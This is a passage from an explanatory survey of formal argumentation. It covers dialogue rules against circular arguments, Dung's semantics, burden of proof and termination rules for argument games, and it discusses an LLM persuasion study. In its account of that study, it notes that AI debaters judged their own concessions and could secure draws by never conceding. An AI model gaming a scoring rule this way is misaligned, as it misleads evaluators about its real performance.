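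Mackenzie later relaxed the rule so that a ground need only be "acceptable" to the challenger, meaning that it either is not under challenge or follows from the challenger's commitments by modus ponens (the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q"). A can then cite the authors' care again, because B has not disputed the forty patches or their relevance.

Yuan and colleagues found that this version is too lenient in a different way. When one program was asked why truth is always on the side of most people, it answered that capital punishment is not acceptable, which was the thesis it was supposed to be proving. The rules allowed this answer because the program's opponent had argued for the opposite thesis but had never formally challenged this one.

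Their own system, DE, records what a party has asserted separately from what it has merely left unchallenged, and allows challenges only to the other side's assertions. A ground is acceptable if the challenger is committed to it, if it follows from the challenger's commitments by modus ponens, or if it has never been in the challenger's commitment store. Suppose Simon asserts P, Chris challenges it, Simon offers R, and Chris challenges R. R was legal because it was new to Chris's store. Simon cannot now offer P in support of R, because P has already been in Chris's store and Chris no longer accepts it.

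In three debates under DE, the programs made 146 legal moves. Eleven of these answered a challenge, and the researchers found that none of the eleven begged the question. They also agreed with the referee's decision to reject three other moves as question-begging. DE appears to be an improvement, but the sample is tiny and DE's own designers judged the moves.

### Circles that return

DE again permits the circular argument that Woods and Walton found. Suppose A asserts that the authors are careful, B asks why, and A says that their tests are thorough. B accepts that the authors are careful. Later B challenges the claim that the tests are thorough, and A answers that the authors are careful. DE allows this answer because B is committed to the authors' being careful. The original DC would forbid it, since none of its listed rules ever removes B's earlier challenge to that claim. DC would forbid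 the answer even if B had since found an excellent independent reason to think the authors careful, so it blocks some good arguments. Under DE, B has to notice the circle and can then stop it by withdrawing both claims, after which neither is an acceptable ground for the other.

Rewording is harder to stop. Walton discusses Richard Whately's textbook example of an argument that unlimited freedom of speech must be good for the state because it is highly conducive to the interests of the community that everyone should enjoy perfect liberty to express their sentiments. Both halves make the same claim, but a program that compares sentences would enter them in the store as two statements. In DE, a ground is legal if it is new, so A's claim 4 would be allowed because it would count as new to B. B could challenge each new version once, and A could then produce another. A could also offer something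 irrelevant. In one DE debate, a program answered a question about scientific techniques by saying that murderers should receive capital punishment, and the rules allowed it.

One answer is to restrict the language. Hamblin's basic game has a fixed stock of simple statements and defines some statements as equivalent. Moore and Hobbes recommend a limited set of expressions, which users might pick from a menu, so that a computer doesn't have to work out what they mean. This would suit a tutoring program with a prepared topic. If two language models debated a patch in ordinary English, a person or another model would have to decide which sentences make the same claim.

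### Language models under dialogue rules

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, use language models for this work. Their platform, PERSUASIO, adapts the framework in Prakken's survey to free text. A model labels each sentence as one of six moves, the five in the table above plus "P since S", which gives S as grounds for P. Models also update the commitment stores, checking before they add a statement whether the store already contains it or something similar in meaning.

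The study covered 192 debates about how far the British government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were thirteen computer science students and nine systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, models from 2024 and 2025. Each model ran alone, as a group of cooperating agents, and as a group that could also look up stored arguments. Two systems faced each other in 144 debates, a person faced a system in 36, and two people faced each other in 12. A debater won when the opponent conceded the debater's opening claim or withdrew their own. A debate was a draw if nobody had won after 40 turns or, when a person took part, after 30 minutes.

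Robinson and colleagues then ranked the 22 debaters by these results, and again by 9,702 judgements from online readers who compared excerpts for persuasiveness. The nine AI systems took the top nine places in the readers' ranking. In the ranking by results, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. The two rankings ordered 38% of all pairs of debaters differently. Readers' judgements were a poor guide to which debaters would get an opponent to give way.

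The researchers call the ranking by results "logical" persuasiveness, which is too generous. Each AI system decided for itself whether it had conceded or withdrawn its opening claim, so a system could avoid losing by never doing either and get a draw, which counted as half a win. The instructions also encouraged stubbornness, because they ranked concessions and withdrawals as the least persuasive moves and new claims as the most persuasive, above reasons given in answer to a challenge.

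The study doesn't report how often the models followed the rules. The single-model systems had the list of permitted replies in their instructions, while in the multi-agent systems a separate component determined which kinds of reply were allowed before any reply was written. Checking compliance afterwards would require labelling the moves correctly, and the models were mediocre at this. On 60 test sentences, they scored about 0.60 to 0.62 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the types of move, where 1 is perfect. They often confused challenges with ordinary questions, and GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78 when the researchers left challenges out. DC would be especially vulnerable to this confusion, because a challenge mislabelled as a question would not enter the store, so the challenged statement would remain available as a ground.

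PERSUASIO has no rule like Mackenzie's. Its list of permitted replies lets a debater answer "why P?" with any grounds, including a statement the opponent has already challenged. The check for similar meaning keeps duplicates out of the store but does not forbid a debater from repeating a claim. A's four claims about the patch would therefore be legal, even if the model detected that claim 4 repeats claim 1.

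## Who wins when arguments attack each other in a loop?

Two debaters can obey all the rules that determine which moves are legal, such as DC and DE, and still finish with arguments that attack each other. A judge then has to decide which arguments to accept. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) started from the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" and gave computer scientists the standard way to decide.

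### Dung's framework

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. One can draw it as dots joined by arrows, where each dot is a whole argument and each arrow is an attack. The framework leaves out each argument's wording, its grounds and who made it.

The holiday debate between Alice and Bob gives a small example, with three arguments:

- Z: the traveller should go to Bali.
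- Y: the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali.
- X: an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

Y attacks Z, and X attacks Y. To find out which arguments survive, Dung needs four definitions, which apply to any set of arguments S:

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S defends an argument if, for each attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker.
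- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- The characteristic function F turns S into F(S), the set of all arguments that S defends.

Even the empty set ∅ defends an argument that has no attackers, because there is nothing to defend it against.

The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. With finitely many arguments, you can find it by applying F to the empty set, then to the result, and so on until the set stops changing. In the holiday debate, F(∅) = {X}, because only X has no attackers. Then F({X}) = {X, Z}, because X attacks Z's only attacker. Applying F again changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {X, Z} and Bob wins.

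A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. In the holiday debate, {X, Z} is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. Dung proved that the three definitions agree in any framework without an endless chain of arguments in which each attacks the one before. In a finite debate, such a chain requires a loop, so the choice of definition matters only if there is a loop.

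An argument from outside the loop can still settle the matter. In an example of Dung's, two people, here called Iris and Amir, argue about which of their warring countries is blocking negotiations. Iris says her government can't negotiate because Amir's doesn't recognise it. Amir replies that Iris's government doesn't recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other. Iris then says that Amir's government is a terrorist government, which attacks Amir's reply, and Amir has no answer. F(∅) contains only this new argument, and applying F again adds Iris's opening argument, so Iris wins on every definition.

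An unanswered argument counts as established in this system, whatever its quality. In a debate with a turn limit, the last speaker can therefore always establish an argument, because the opponent has no turn left to answer it.

### Three loops worked by hand

Dung illustrates mutual attack with two arguments about Richard Nixon. X is the argument that Nixon is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and Y is the argument that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker. Each attacks the other, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. But {X} and {Y} are both admissible, because each argument attacks its only attacker. {X, Y} is not conflict-free, so the preferred extensions are {X} and {Y}. Both are also stable, because each attacks the one argument it leaves out.

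Suppose three inspectors each file a report claiming that the next inspector's report is worthless. Report X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. The grounded extension is again empty. {X} is not admissible, because Z attacks X and only Y attacks Z. Adding Y doesn't help, because X attacks Y. The same reasoning rules out {Y} and {Z}, so the only preferred extension is the empty set. No stable extension exists, because each report attacks only one of the other two.

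Dung found the same pattern in a version of the stable marriage problem in which anyone may marry anyone. If A loves B, B loves C and C loves A, then whichever two pair up, one of them would rather be with the third. Dung concluded that a framework without a stable extension does not necessarily contain a mistake, because the situation it describes may have no stable solution.

The outcome depends on the length of the loop, because the arguments around it must be alternately accepted and rejected. This works with two arguments, but with three, the alternation leads back to the first argument with the opposite verdict. A more general theorem of Dung's implies that in a finite framework with no loops of odd length, every preferred extension is stable.

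Some researchers have dropped the requirement of defence so that arguments in odd loops can be accepted. Naive semantics accepts any conflict-free set that is not part of a larger conflict-free set, so it allows any one of the three inspectors' reports. But it ignores the direction of attacks, so in the holiday debate it would also allow {Y}, the passport objection that Bob has answered. cf2 is a more careful alternative, but its definition can break down when there are infinitely many arguments, as *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)* (2025) explains. That is a drawback for modelling disputes in which someone can always add another objection.

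The last case has four arguments. Z is that the patch is safe because the company tested everything that matters. Y is that nobody tested what happens when two people save the same file at once, so it attacks Z. W is that the day shift ran that test, and X is that the night shift ran it. W and X attack each other because there was time for only one run, and both attack Y.

Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. {W, Z} is admissible because W attacks both X, which attacks W, and Y, which attacks Z. {X, Z} is also admissible because X attacks both W and Y. These two sets are the preferred extensions, and both are stable.

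| Framework | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y attack each other | ∅ | {X} and {Y} | {X} and {Y} |
| X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, Z attacks X | ∅ | ∅ | none exist |
| W and X attack each other, both attack Y, Y attacks Z | ∅ | {W, Z} and {X, Z} | {W, Z} and {X, Z} |

In the last row, Z belongs to every preferred extension but not to the grounded extension. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin call this "floating" acceptance in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*. The manager seems right to accept Z if one of the two shifts must have run the test. But a disagreement about who ran it is also some evidence that nobody did, which the calculation does not account for.

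### Why self-defence is not enough for the grounded extension

In the Nixon case, X's only defender is X itself. The grounded extension excludes such arguments because it is the largest strongly admissible set. In a strongly admissible set, each attacked member is defended by other members, which themselves form a strongly admissible set. Any defence therefore traces back to an argument with no attackers.

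Baroni and colleagues also number arguments in a way that shows this. An accepted argument with no attackers gets the number 1. A rejected argument gets one more than the lowest number among its accepted attackers. Any other accepted argument gets one more than the highest number among its rejected attackers. In the holiday debate, X gets 1, Y gets 2 and Z gets 3. If someone accepts X and rejects Y in the Nixon case, X's number must be one more than Y's and Y's must be one more than X's, which no finite numbers can satisfy. Woods and Walton suggested a similar order, in which a conclusion must be established later than its premise.

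A preferred extension needs no such order, only a position that can counter every attack on it, and X can do this on its own. X doesn't beg the question by defending itself, because its ground, that Nixon is a Republican, doesn't depend on its conclusion. The only problem is that Y has its own ground too, and nothing in the framework favours either argument.

### Who bears the burden of proof?

Suppose two laboratories tested the patch and disagreed. A argues that the patch is safe because the first laboratory passed it, and that the second used faulty equipment. B argues that the patch is unsafe because the second laboratory failed it, and that the first used faulty equipment. Each argument attacks the other, so the manager's decision depends on the rule for acting on the result.

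| The manager installs the patch if... | Decision | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| A's argument is in the grounded extension | don't install | A |
| A's argument is in every preferred extension | don't install | A |
| A's argument is in at least one preferred extension | install | B |
| B's argument is not in the grounded extension | install | B |

The choice of semantics, the rule for which sets of arguments to accept, is therefore a choice about the burden of proof. A designer also has to specify whose argument needs to pass the test, because the first and last rows both use the grounded extension and still give opposite decisions.

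Each choice gives debaters a different easy way to win. If A's argument must be in the grounded extension, B can block it with any objection that A can answer only by repeating that argument. If the argument only has to be in one preferred extension, A can defend it against the same objection just by attacking back.

*On ASPIC+ and Defeasible Logic*, by Lam, Governatori and Riveret, gives a legal example in which two formal systems reach different results from the same rules. Two equally strong pieces of evidence conflict over whether the defendant was responsible for a crime. A responsible defendant is guilty, but the law presumes the defendant not guilty. In defeasible logic, whose rules allow exceptions, the verdict is not guilty. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so responsibility is not established and the rule for guilt does not apply. ASPIC+, which builds arguments from premises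 and rules and then applies Dung's definitions, gives no verdict under the grounded extension. The argument for guilt is in doubt but undefeated, so it can still attack the presumption of innocence.

Preferred extensions don't settle this case either. Two of the three lead to acquittal and the third to conviction. One of the two that lead to acquittal even accepts that the defendant was responsible, because the presumption of innocence can defend itself against the argument for guilt.

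The difference affects later conclusions too. Lam and colleagues add a rule that compensates people who were wrongly accused. In standard defeasible logic, the defendant gets both an acquittal and compensation, even though the evidence of responsibility hasn't been refuted. In a variant that carries the doubt forward from responsibility to guilt, the defendant gets neither.

### Loops of support

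The loops so far have consisted of attacks, but in the original patch dispute A's claims support one another in a circle, and B asks for reasons without attacking anything. Dung's framework represents A's whole argument as a single dot. No attack arrows point to it, so it belongs to F(∅) and A wins immediately. A would still win if each of its four claims had its own dot, because all four would be unattacked. B could attack the argument as circular, but would first have to notice the circle.

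The circle becomes visible when arguments have an inner structure. In ASPIC+, an argument is either a premise from an agreed list or the result of applying a rule to arguments that one has already built. Suppose that the only agreed premise is claim 2, that the patch passes its tests, and that there are three rules:

- From claims 2 and 3, infer claim 1 (the patch is safe).
- From claim 4, infer claim 3 (the tests' authors are careful).
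- From claim 1, infer claim 4 (the authors write safe patches like this one).

To use the first rule, A needs claim 3, which requires claim 4, which requires claim 1. A therefore has no rule it can apply first, and so has no argument that the patch is safe. If the parties also agree that the authors have written forty trouble-free patches and that this record shows they are careful, A can derive claim 3 and then claim 1.

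In *Defeasible Logic Programming: An Argumentative Approach*, García and Simari rule out circular arguments with a similar requirement. A derivation in their system is a finite list of statements, each of which is either a fact or follows by a rule from statements earlier in the list. A program with rules but no facts therefore can't derive anything. They also require an argument to use a minimal set of rules, so A can't add circular steps to a sound argument from the forty patches.

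Another approach allows circular arguments but never counts them as acceptable. If one keeps asking for the grounds of A's claims, the circle becomes an infinite argument: claim 1 because of claim 3, because of claim 4, because of claim 1, and so on. *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic* (Governatori, Maher and colleagues) interprets defeasible logic in terms of Dung-style arguments. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) describes this approach as one in which arguments may be infinite, but only finite arguments can be acceptable. The purpose is to avoid endorsing circular arguments and infinite regress.

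Infinite arguments can still stop others from being acceptable in that approach. Suppose A has a good argument in a debate, and B replies that the patch is unsafe because its authors are careless, and that they are careless because they write unsafe patches like this one. B's circular reply could not succeed, but it might prevent A's argument from succeeding. It would have no effect in ASPIC+, which allows only finite arguments. *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) describes a version of defeasible logic with a condition called failure-by-looping, under which an attempt to derive a claim fails if it leads back to the same claim.

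### Support that starts from evidence

Oren and Norman, in *Semantics for Evidence-Based Argumentation*, add support to Dung's framework as a second relation between arguments, alongside attack. A special argument, η (eta), stands for support from the environment, such as a reliable observation. An argument has evidential support from a set S if η supports it directly, or if arguments in S support it and each of those has evidential support from the rest of S.

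The circle fails because A must support each claim with "the rest of S", which excludes the claim itself. To support claim 1, A uses claims 2 and 3. To support claim 3, A must set claim 3 aside and use claim 4. To support claim 4, A must set claim 4 aside too and use claim 1. But claim 1 again needs claim 3, which is no longer available. A therefore runs out of arguments unless η supports one of the claims in the circle.

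The same condition applies to attacks, so an argument needs defending only against attackers that have evidential support. This could help against endless objections. If B objects that nobody tried the patch in a leap year, A would need to answer only if B had some evidence for the objection.

Critics had argued that support is inference and belongs inside arguments, as in ASPIC+, or that Dung's framework already expresses it, since one argument can help another by attacking its attackers. Oren and Norman accept much of this criticism of earlier support-based frameworks. They reply that evidential support serves a different purpose, distinguishing arguments that can stand alone from those that need a chain of support leading back to evidence.

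Oren and Norman give the example of two witnesses in the dark. One says that a man flew by waving his arms, and the other says that he didn't. Because it was dark, both may be wrong, and the claim that the man flew has no support left. If the witnesses had disagreed about a bird, one could still accept that it flew, because birds normally fly. Oren and Norman represent this background knowledge as support from η, so deciding what η supports is another way of assigning the burden of proof. If the manager assumes by default that the authors took care, A's argument succeeds until B attacks it.

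All these systems rule out circular support only relative to a list of premises, facts or evidence. If A gets claim 4 onto that list as a separate observation about the authors, the argument passes every test in this section. Someone still has to notice that claim 4 includes claim 1, as the record-keeper in DC had to.

### Loops and numerical strengths

Some systems give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses one such method, DF-QuAD, in which every argument starts with a base strength β. A single attacker of strength s reduces this to β(1 − s), and a single supporter of strength s raises it to β + (1 − β)s.

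Without loops the calculation is simple, because each step uses only strengths already calculated. If the three arguments in the holiday debate all have a base strength of 0.5, X stays at 0.5 because it has no attackers. Y falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and Z to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375.

In a loop, each argument's strength depends on another strength that is still unknown. Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from the base strengths, may never settle on a result. For example, if two arguments with base strength 1 attack each other, both fall to 0, then return to 1, and so on forever. Loops of support can settle on an absurd answer. If two claims with base strength 0.5 support each other, both rise to 0.75, then to 0.875, and approach 1, although neither has any evidence behind it.

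One solution is to build the graph so that it can't contain a loop. When two pieces of retrieved evidence contradict each other, Han and colleagues' system adds an attack only from the more credible piece to the less credible one. Each piece in a chain of attacks is therefore less credible than the one before it, so the chain can't return to its start. But the system adds no attack between contradictory pieces that are equally credible, so the grounded extension can contain both.

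For graphs that may have loops, Han and colleagues describe a different method, called quadratic energy. The strengths change continuously from their base values, and if they settle, the values they reach are the final strengths. The formula also dampens the effect of other arguments by replacing s with s²/(1 + s²). Two mutual attackers with base strength 1 now settle at about 0.68 each. Two claims with base strength 0.5 that support each other settle at about 0.65, so each still gains 0.15 from circular support alone.

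## What makes a formal dispute end?

Given a full list of arguments and attacks, the definitions of the grounded and preferred extensions determine which arguments are acceptable. An argument game reaches the same answer by having two players argue over the list. But a game can go on for ever, so its designers need rules that make it stop, and those rules affect who wins.

Modgil and Caminada describe the standard game in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*. A proponent opens with the argument to be tested. The opponent plays an argument that attacks it, the proponent plays one that attacks the opponent's, and so on. This sequence is called a dispute, and a player who has no reply loses. In the holiday debate, Bob is the proponent, and he wins because Alice has no reply to his point about expedited passports.

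A player who loses one dispute can go back to an earlier move and try something else, so the possible disputes form a tree. To show that the opening argument is acceptable, the proponent needs a winning strategy. Such a strategy includes at least one reply to every attack the rules allow, and the proponent wins every dispute played under it after finitely many moves.

### Who may repeat an argument?

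In the Nixon case, arguments X (Nixon is a Republican, so he is not a pacifist) and Y (Nixon is a Quaker, so he is a pacifist) attack each other. The proponent can open with X, the opponent can answer with Y, and the two can repeat these arguments forever. A rule that forbids one player to repeat an argument within a dispute makes the dispute end, but the designer has to choose which player the rule applies to.

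| Move | Grounded game: proponent may not repeat | Preferred game: opponent may not repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proponent plays X | Proponent plays X |
| 2 | Opponent plays Y | Opponent plays Y |
| 3 | Proponent has only X, already used | Proponent plays X again |
| 4 | | Opponent has only Y, already used |
| Winner | **Opponent** | **Proponent** |

The arguments are the same in both games, and the repetition rule alone decides the winner. Each result is correct under its own definition, because a preferred extension lets X defend itself and the grounded extension does not. The proponent also loses the first game and wins the second if Y is the opening argument.

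In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada gives a more intuitive reason for the second rule. The opponent's moves are in effect questions, and there is no point in repeating a question the proponent has already answered. The proponent may need to repeat an answer, because one answer can deal with several questions. The first rule suits a more sceptical opponent. In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, Caminada and Podlaszewski recast grounded acceptance as a dialogue in Mackenzie's style and show that an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent.

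In the preferred game, the proponent, A, can win every dispute and still have a bad case. Suppose B objects that nobody tested whether the patch saves files properly, and also that nobody tested its menus. A answers the first objection by saying that the night shift spent its only test run on saving. In a separate dispute, A answers the second by saying that the night shift spent that run on the menus. B can use each answer to attack the other, but A can repeat the answer under attack, and B may not repeat its attack. A therefore wins both disputes, even though its answers contradict each other.

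Modgil and Caminada therefore also require that no two arguments in the proponent's winning strategy attack each other. The grounded game needs no separate check, because an opponent who can repeat arguments can exploit any such conflict. Caminada's own version of the preferred game is a single discussion in which the opponent may question any earlier move. The opponent wins if the proponent has to accept and reject the same argument, so B could expose A's contradiction within that discussion.

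### How long can a game take?

In a framework with n arguments, a player who may not repeat an argument can make at most n moves. The players alternate, so the other player can make at most n + 1, and the dispute can have at most 2n + 1 moves. With ten arguments, the limit is 21.

One can also prove that a game ends by finding a quantity that falls with every move and cannot fall for ever. In a game from *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (2026), the proponent plays sets of arguments and the opponent replies with single ones. The opponent can reply only with arguments from the grounded extension, each time choosing one that entered it at an earlier stage than the last reply. There is a first stage, so the game must end, even though this strategy has no rule about repetition.

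Each dispute is short, but a game may contain very many. Suppose a player always has two possible replies, each of which attacks both of the possible previous moves. After thirty rounds, the framework contains only 61 arguments, including the opening one, but the tree contains 2³⁰ disputes, which is more than a billion. Caminada leaves tree-based games out of his detailed treatment because they can grow exponentially in this way.

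For the grounded extension, a program can avoid the tree by starting from the unattacked arguments and working outwards, which takes polynomial time. No such shortcut is known for preferred extensions. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one of them is NP-complete, so a proposed answer can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Deciding whether it belongs to all of them is thought to be harder. Even a short proof can be hard to find. In Caminada's game, a proponent who sticks to a consistent position wins after 2k + 1 moves in total, where k is the number of arguments that position rejects. Checking that k is as small as possible is itself a hard problem.

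These results assume that both players know all the arguments. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) studies players who each have private knowledge, and quotes a courtroom exchange to show the difficulty this creates. A prosecutor says that the police found the accused's ID card near the scene of a murder, and the accused answers that the card had been stolen. Later the accused claims to have been at a facility at the time of the murder. But nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so the prosecutor can use the alibi to rebut the claim that the card was stolen.

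A player can therefore lose by saying too much. In one of the paper's examples a player wins by revealing as little as possible, and in another a player can win only by revealing everything. Governatori and colleagues prove that choosing what to reveal each turn is NP-complete, even when working out what follows from the revealed rules is easy. So even if the game is guaranteed to end, an honest player with the better case may not find the winning moves.

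### Defeated arguments that come back in disguise

A ban on repetition works only if the rules make repeated arguments recognisable. Suppose A argues that a patch is safe because its authors are careful, and that they are careful because forty of their patches ran without trouble. B attacks the middle step, saying the authors are careless because they skipped a review. Neither piece of evidence about the authors is stronger. A now replies, "The authors are careful, because forty of their patches ran without trouble."

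Taken as a whole, this reply is a new argument, because A's first argument had a different conclusion. It attacks B's objection, and B would have to repeat that objection to answer it. If the only rule is that nobody may repeat an argument, A wins by reusing the part of its first argument that B attacked.

García and Simari designed their system, defeasible logic programming, to prevent this. They call a sequence in which each argument defeats the one before it an argumentation line. A proper defeater is stronger than the argument it attacks, while a blocking defeater is neither stronger nor weaker. A line is acceptable if it meets four conditions:

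1. The line is finite.
2. Each side's arguments are consistent with one another and with the agreed facts and strict rules.
3. No argument is identical to, or part of, an argument earlier in the line.
4. Only a proper defeater may answer a blocking defeater.

Condition 3 rules out A's reply, so B's objection stands and A's argument fails. If the program has finitely many rules, it yields finitely many arguments, so condition 3 also ensures that every line ends. García and Simari allow programs with infinitely many rules, so they also need condition 1. To reach a verdict, they build a tree of all acceptable lines and work back from the ends. An argument with no reply is undefeated, and any other argument is defeated if at least one reply to it is undefeated.

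Condition 2 concerns a player who shifts position to escape an attack. Suppose A's second argument defeats B's objection but contradicts A's first argument. B could then use A's first argument to attack the second. A rule that forbids only the reuse of an argument would break this loop by stopping B, and A would win. García and Simari break it by forbidding A's second argument, so A loses.

García and Simari explain condition 4 with a tiger called Hobbes. The first argument is that Hobbes is not dangerous because he is a baby, the second is that he is dangerous because he is a tiger, and the third is that he is not dangerous because he is a pet. All three are equally strong. Without condition 4, the third argument would defeat the second, and the first would then stand only because two arguments outnumber one.

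The same condition can settle a question that other systems leave open. In another of their examples, Nixon lives in Chicago, where people usually own guns unless they are pacifists. The argument that Nixon has no gun rests on his being a pacifist, because he is a Quaker. The argument that he is not a pacifist, because he is a Republican, blocks it. The Quaker argument would ordinarily block the Republican one in turn, but condition 4 forbids this. The system therefore concludes that Nixon has a gun, but leaves open whether he is a pacifist. Several other formalisms conclude neither that he has a gun nor that he doesn't. Since a rule meant to regulate lines of argument can change the verdict in this way, there is reason to check how a termination rule affects verdicts before adopting it.

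### Must every move matter?

A move can be new and still waste time. Prakken proposed a relevance requirement for persuasion dialogues, under which a move is legal only if it changes whether the opening claim currently stands. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar property for trees of disputes, under which every turn must change the outcome of the game.

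Suppose A has cited an outside laboratory that checked the patch, and B objects that the laboratory used only new computers. A's claim no longer stands, so B would gain nothing by adding that nobody tried the patch in a leap year, and the relevance rule makes B wait. Once A shows that the laboratory used old computers too, the claim stands again and B may raise the leap year. The rule keeps B from raising ten objections at once. It also excludes much stalling, since a dodge or a change of topic doesn't change whether the opening claim stands.

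The relevance rule does not guarantee that a dispute will end. B can still raise the ten objections one after another, and each will be relevant when B raises it. Restating an objection that A has already answered would also defeat the claim again, so the rule needs to be combined with a ban on repetition. Someone also has to keep the tree of attacks up to date, because relevance depends on the state of the whole dispute.

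### Disputes that the rules do not end

According to Baroni and colleagues' work on infinite frameworks, most dialogue protocols ensure that disputes end by assuming that there are two parties, that both can see every move, and that both accept some ban on repetition. Disputes that break one of these assumptions can go on forever.

The logicians Dov Gabbay and John Woods describe a tactic called stonewalling, in which one party treats its claim as beyond doubt. Suppose A says that the patch is safe and B objects that the menus are broken. A replies that, since the patch is safe, either the menus are not broken or broken menus do not make a patch unsafe. B then objects that the backups fail, and A answers in the same way. A simple ban on repetition would miss this, because each reply mentions a different objection. Mackenzie's rule would catch it if B had challenged the claim that the patch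 is safe, because A uses that claim as a ground in every reply.

When both sides stonewall, Gabbay and Woods call the exchange a quarrel. One party asserts a claim, the other rejects it, and they continue until somebody says "Perhaps you are right." Whoever tires last wins, which Gabbay and Woods attribute to "dialectical fatigue". The usual rule is that the proponent wins if the opponent concedes, and the opponent wins if the proponent retracts. Baroni and colleagues point out that this rule gives no result if the stonewalling never ends, and that in a quarrel it rewards stamina. It also assumes that one side must win, even though the two positions may be equally acceptable.

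A dispute between programs can continue indefinitely, so it needs an outside limit. *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (Bistarelli, Meo and Taticchi, 2023) describes a language for programming debates with built-in timeouts. An agent can wait a set time for a particular argument to appear in a shared store, and the countdown continues even while another agent is using the processor. Like a turn limit, a timeout ends the wait without showing who was right.

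A process with three parties can cycle even when they all behave sensibly. Baroni and colleagues give a bartering example, retold here with names and groceries.

| Trader | Has | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Abe | apples | bread, cheese, apples |
| Bea | bread | cheese, apples, bread |
| Cal | cheese | apples, bread, cheese |

Each trader knows what one other trader has. Cal offers Bea cheese for bread, Bea offers Abe bread for apples, and Abe offers Cal apples for cheese. Each then finds the offer they received better than the one they made. The rules require them to withdraw their own offer before accepting a conflicting one. All three withdraw at once, which leaves no offer to accept. Each trader is now back at the start, where the reasonable thing is to make the same offer again.

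A ban on repetition would stop the cycle, but the traders have good reason to repeat themselves, because whatever made them withdraw has gone. The framework also dates every offer, so each repeated offer counts as a new argument. A three-way swap would give every trader their first choice, but none of them can see this. Neither can the authority supervising the trading, because it sees the messages and the goods but not the preferences.

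Automated systems can fall into the same pattern. In a second example, Brian turns off the light and leaves his office but forgets his phone. The building locates the phone, infers that Brian is in the office and turns the light on. The camera then shows that the room is empty, so the building turns the light off. The camera doesn't work in the dark, so the building relies on the phone again and turns the light back on. Each component follows its rules correctly, and the loop appears only when they are combined.

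Baroni and colleagues also report an impossibility result for large distributed systems. It covers systems where agents can join and leave, their number has no limit, and they act independently, at their own pace and with no restriction on whom they contact. In such systems, no algorithm is guaranteed to settle from every starting point on a correct and stable verdict about which arguments are defeated. This holds for any semantics that meets some fairly general conditions. Methods that do settle usually assume a fixed set of agents, a central authority, or that agents must reveal the inner structure of their arguments. The result does not apply to a debate between two AI systems before a judge, which has a fixed set of agents and a shared transcript, but it would be more relevant to an open network of AI agents.

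### Finite records of unfinished disputes

Some rules end the record of a dispute without resolving the dispute. Suppose one person argues that the chicken came first, because eggs come from chickens, and another that the egg came first, because chickens come from eggs. The two arguments answer each other indefinitely. Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter keep their argument trees finite by requiring each new argument to use at least one premise that has not appeared above it. After two arguments the premises run out and the tree stops, but Besnard and Hunter say that the argumentation remains "infinite and unresolved".

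If a judge used García and Simari's method to reach a verdict from this tree, the second argument would win because it has no reply. Whichever advocate spoke first, the chicken's or the egg's, would lose, so the verdict would depend entirely on the order of speaking.

A designer can instead allow endless disputes and decide in advance who wins them. In Gale–Stewart games, for example, two players make infinitely many moves, and one of them wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set specified beforehand. *Credulous Acceptability, Poison Games and Modal Logic* (2019) describes a related game linked to argumentation, the Poison Game, in which two players take turns moving around a graph and the opponent poisons every point it visits. The proponent loses if it has no unpoisoned point to move to, and wins if it can keep moving forever.

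Suppose each move must go to an attacker of the current argument. In the Nixon case, the proponent starts at X, the opponent moves to Y and poisons it, and the proponent returns to X. They can repeat this forever, so the proponent wins, as in the preferred game. In the three-inspector case, report X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. The proponent starts at X, the opponent moves to Z and poisons it, and the proponent moves to Y. The opponent then moves to X and poisons it. X's only attacker, Z, is already poisoned, so the proponent loses. This agrees with the earlier finding that no inspector's report belongs to a preferred extension.

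Applying such a rule to a finite framework doesn't require watching endless play. If the players return to the same position and the opponent has poisoned nothing new since they were last there, the opponent has gained nothing by repeating the cycle. Awarding endless play to the opponent instead would give the stricter, grounded result in the Nixon case.

Other endless disputes never return to the same position. Baroni and colleagues take an example from a story by Osvaldo Soriano, in which a goalkeeper prepares for a penalty. The kicker has always kicked to the right, so the keeper should dive right. But the kicker knows that the keeper knows this, so the keeper should dive left. The kicker may expect that too, so the keeper should dive right, and so on. Suppose each new argument attacks the one before it. If the keeper stops after N arguments, the last one is unattacked and the first is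 acceptable only if N is odd, so the direction of the dive depends on where the keeper stops.

The whole chain can still have a finite description. Baroni and colleagues represent arguments as strings of symbols. They use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, to specify which strings are arguments, and an expression to give the attackers of any set of strings. In the goalkeeper example, k can stand for the first argument, kk for the second and kkk for the third. The automaton accepts every string of k's, and each string's attacker has one more k.

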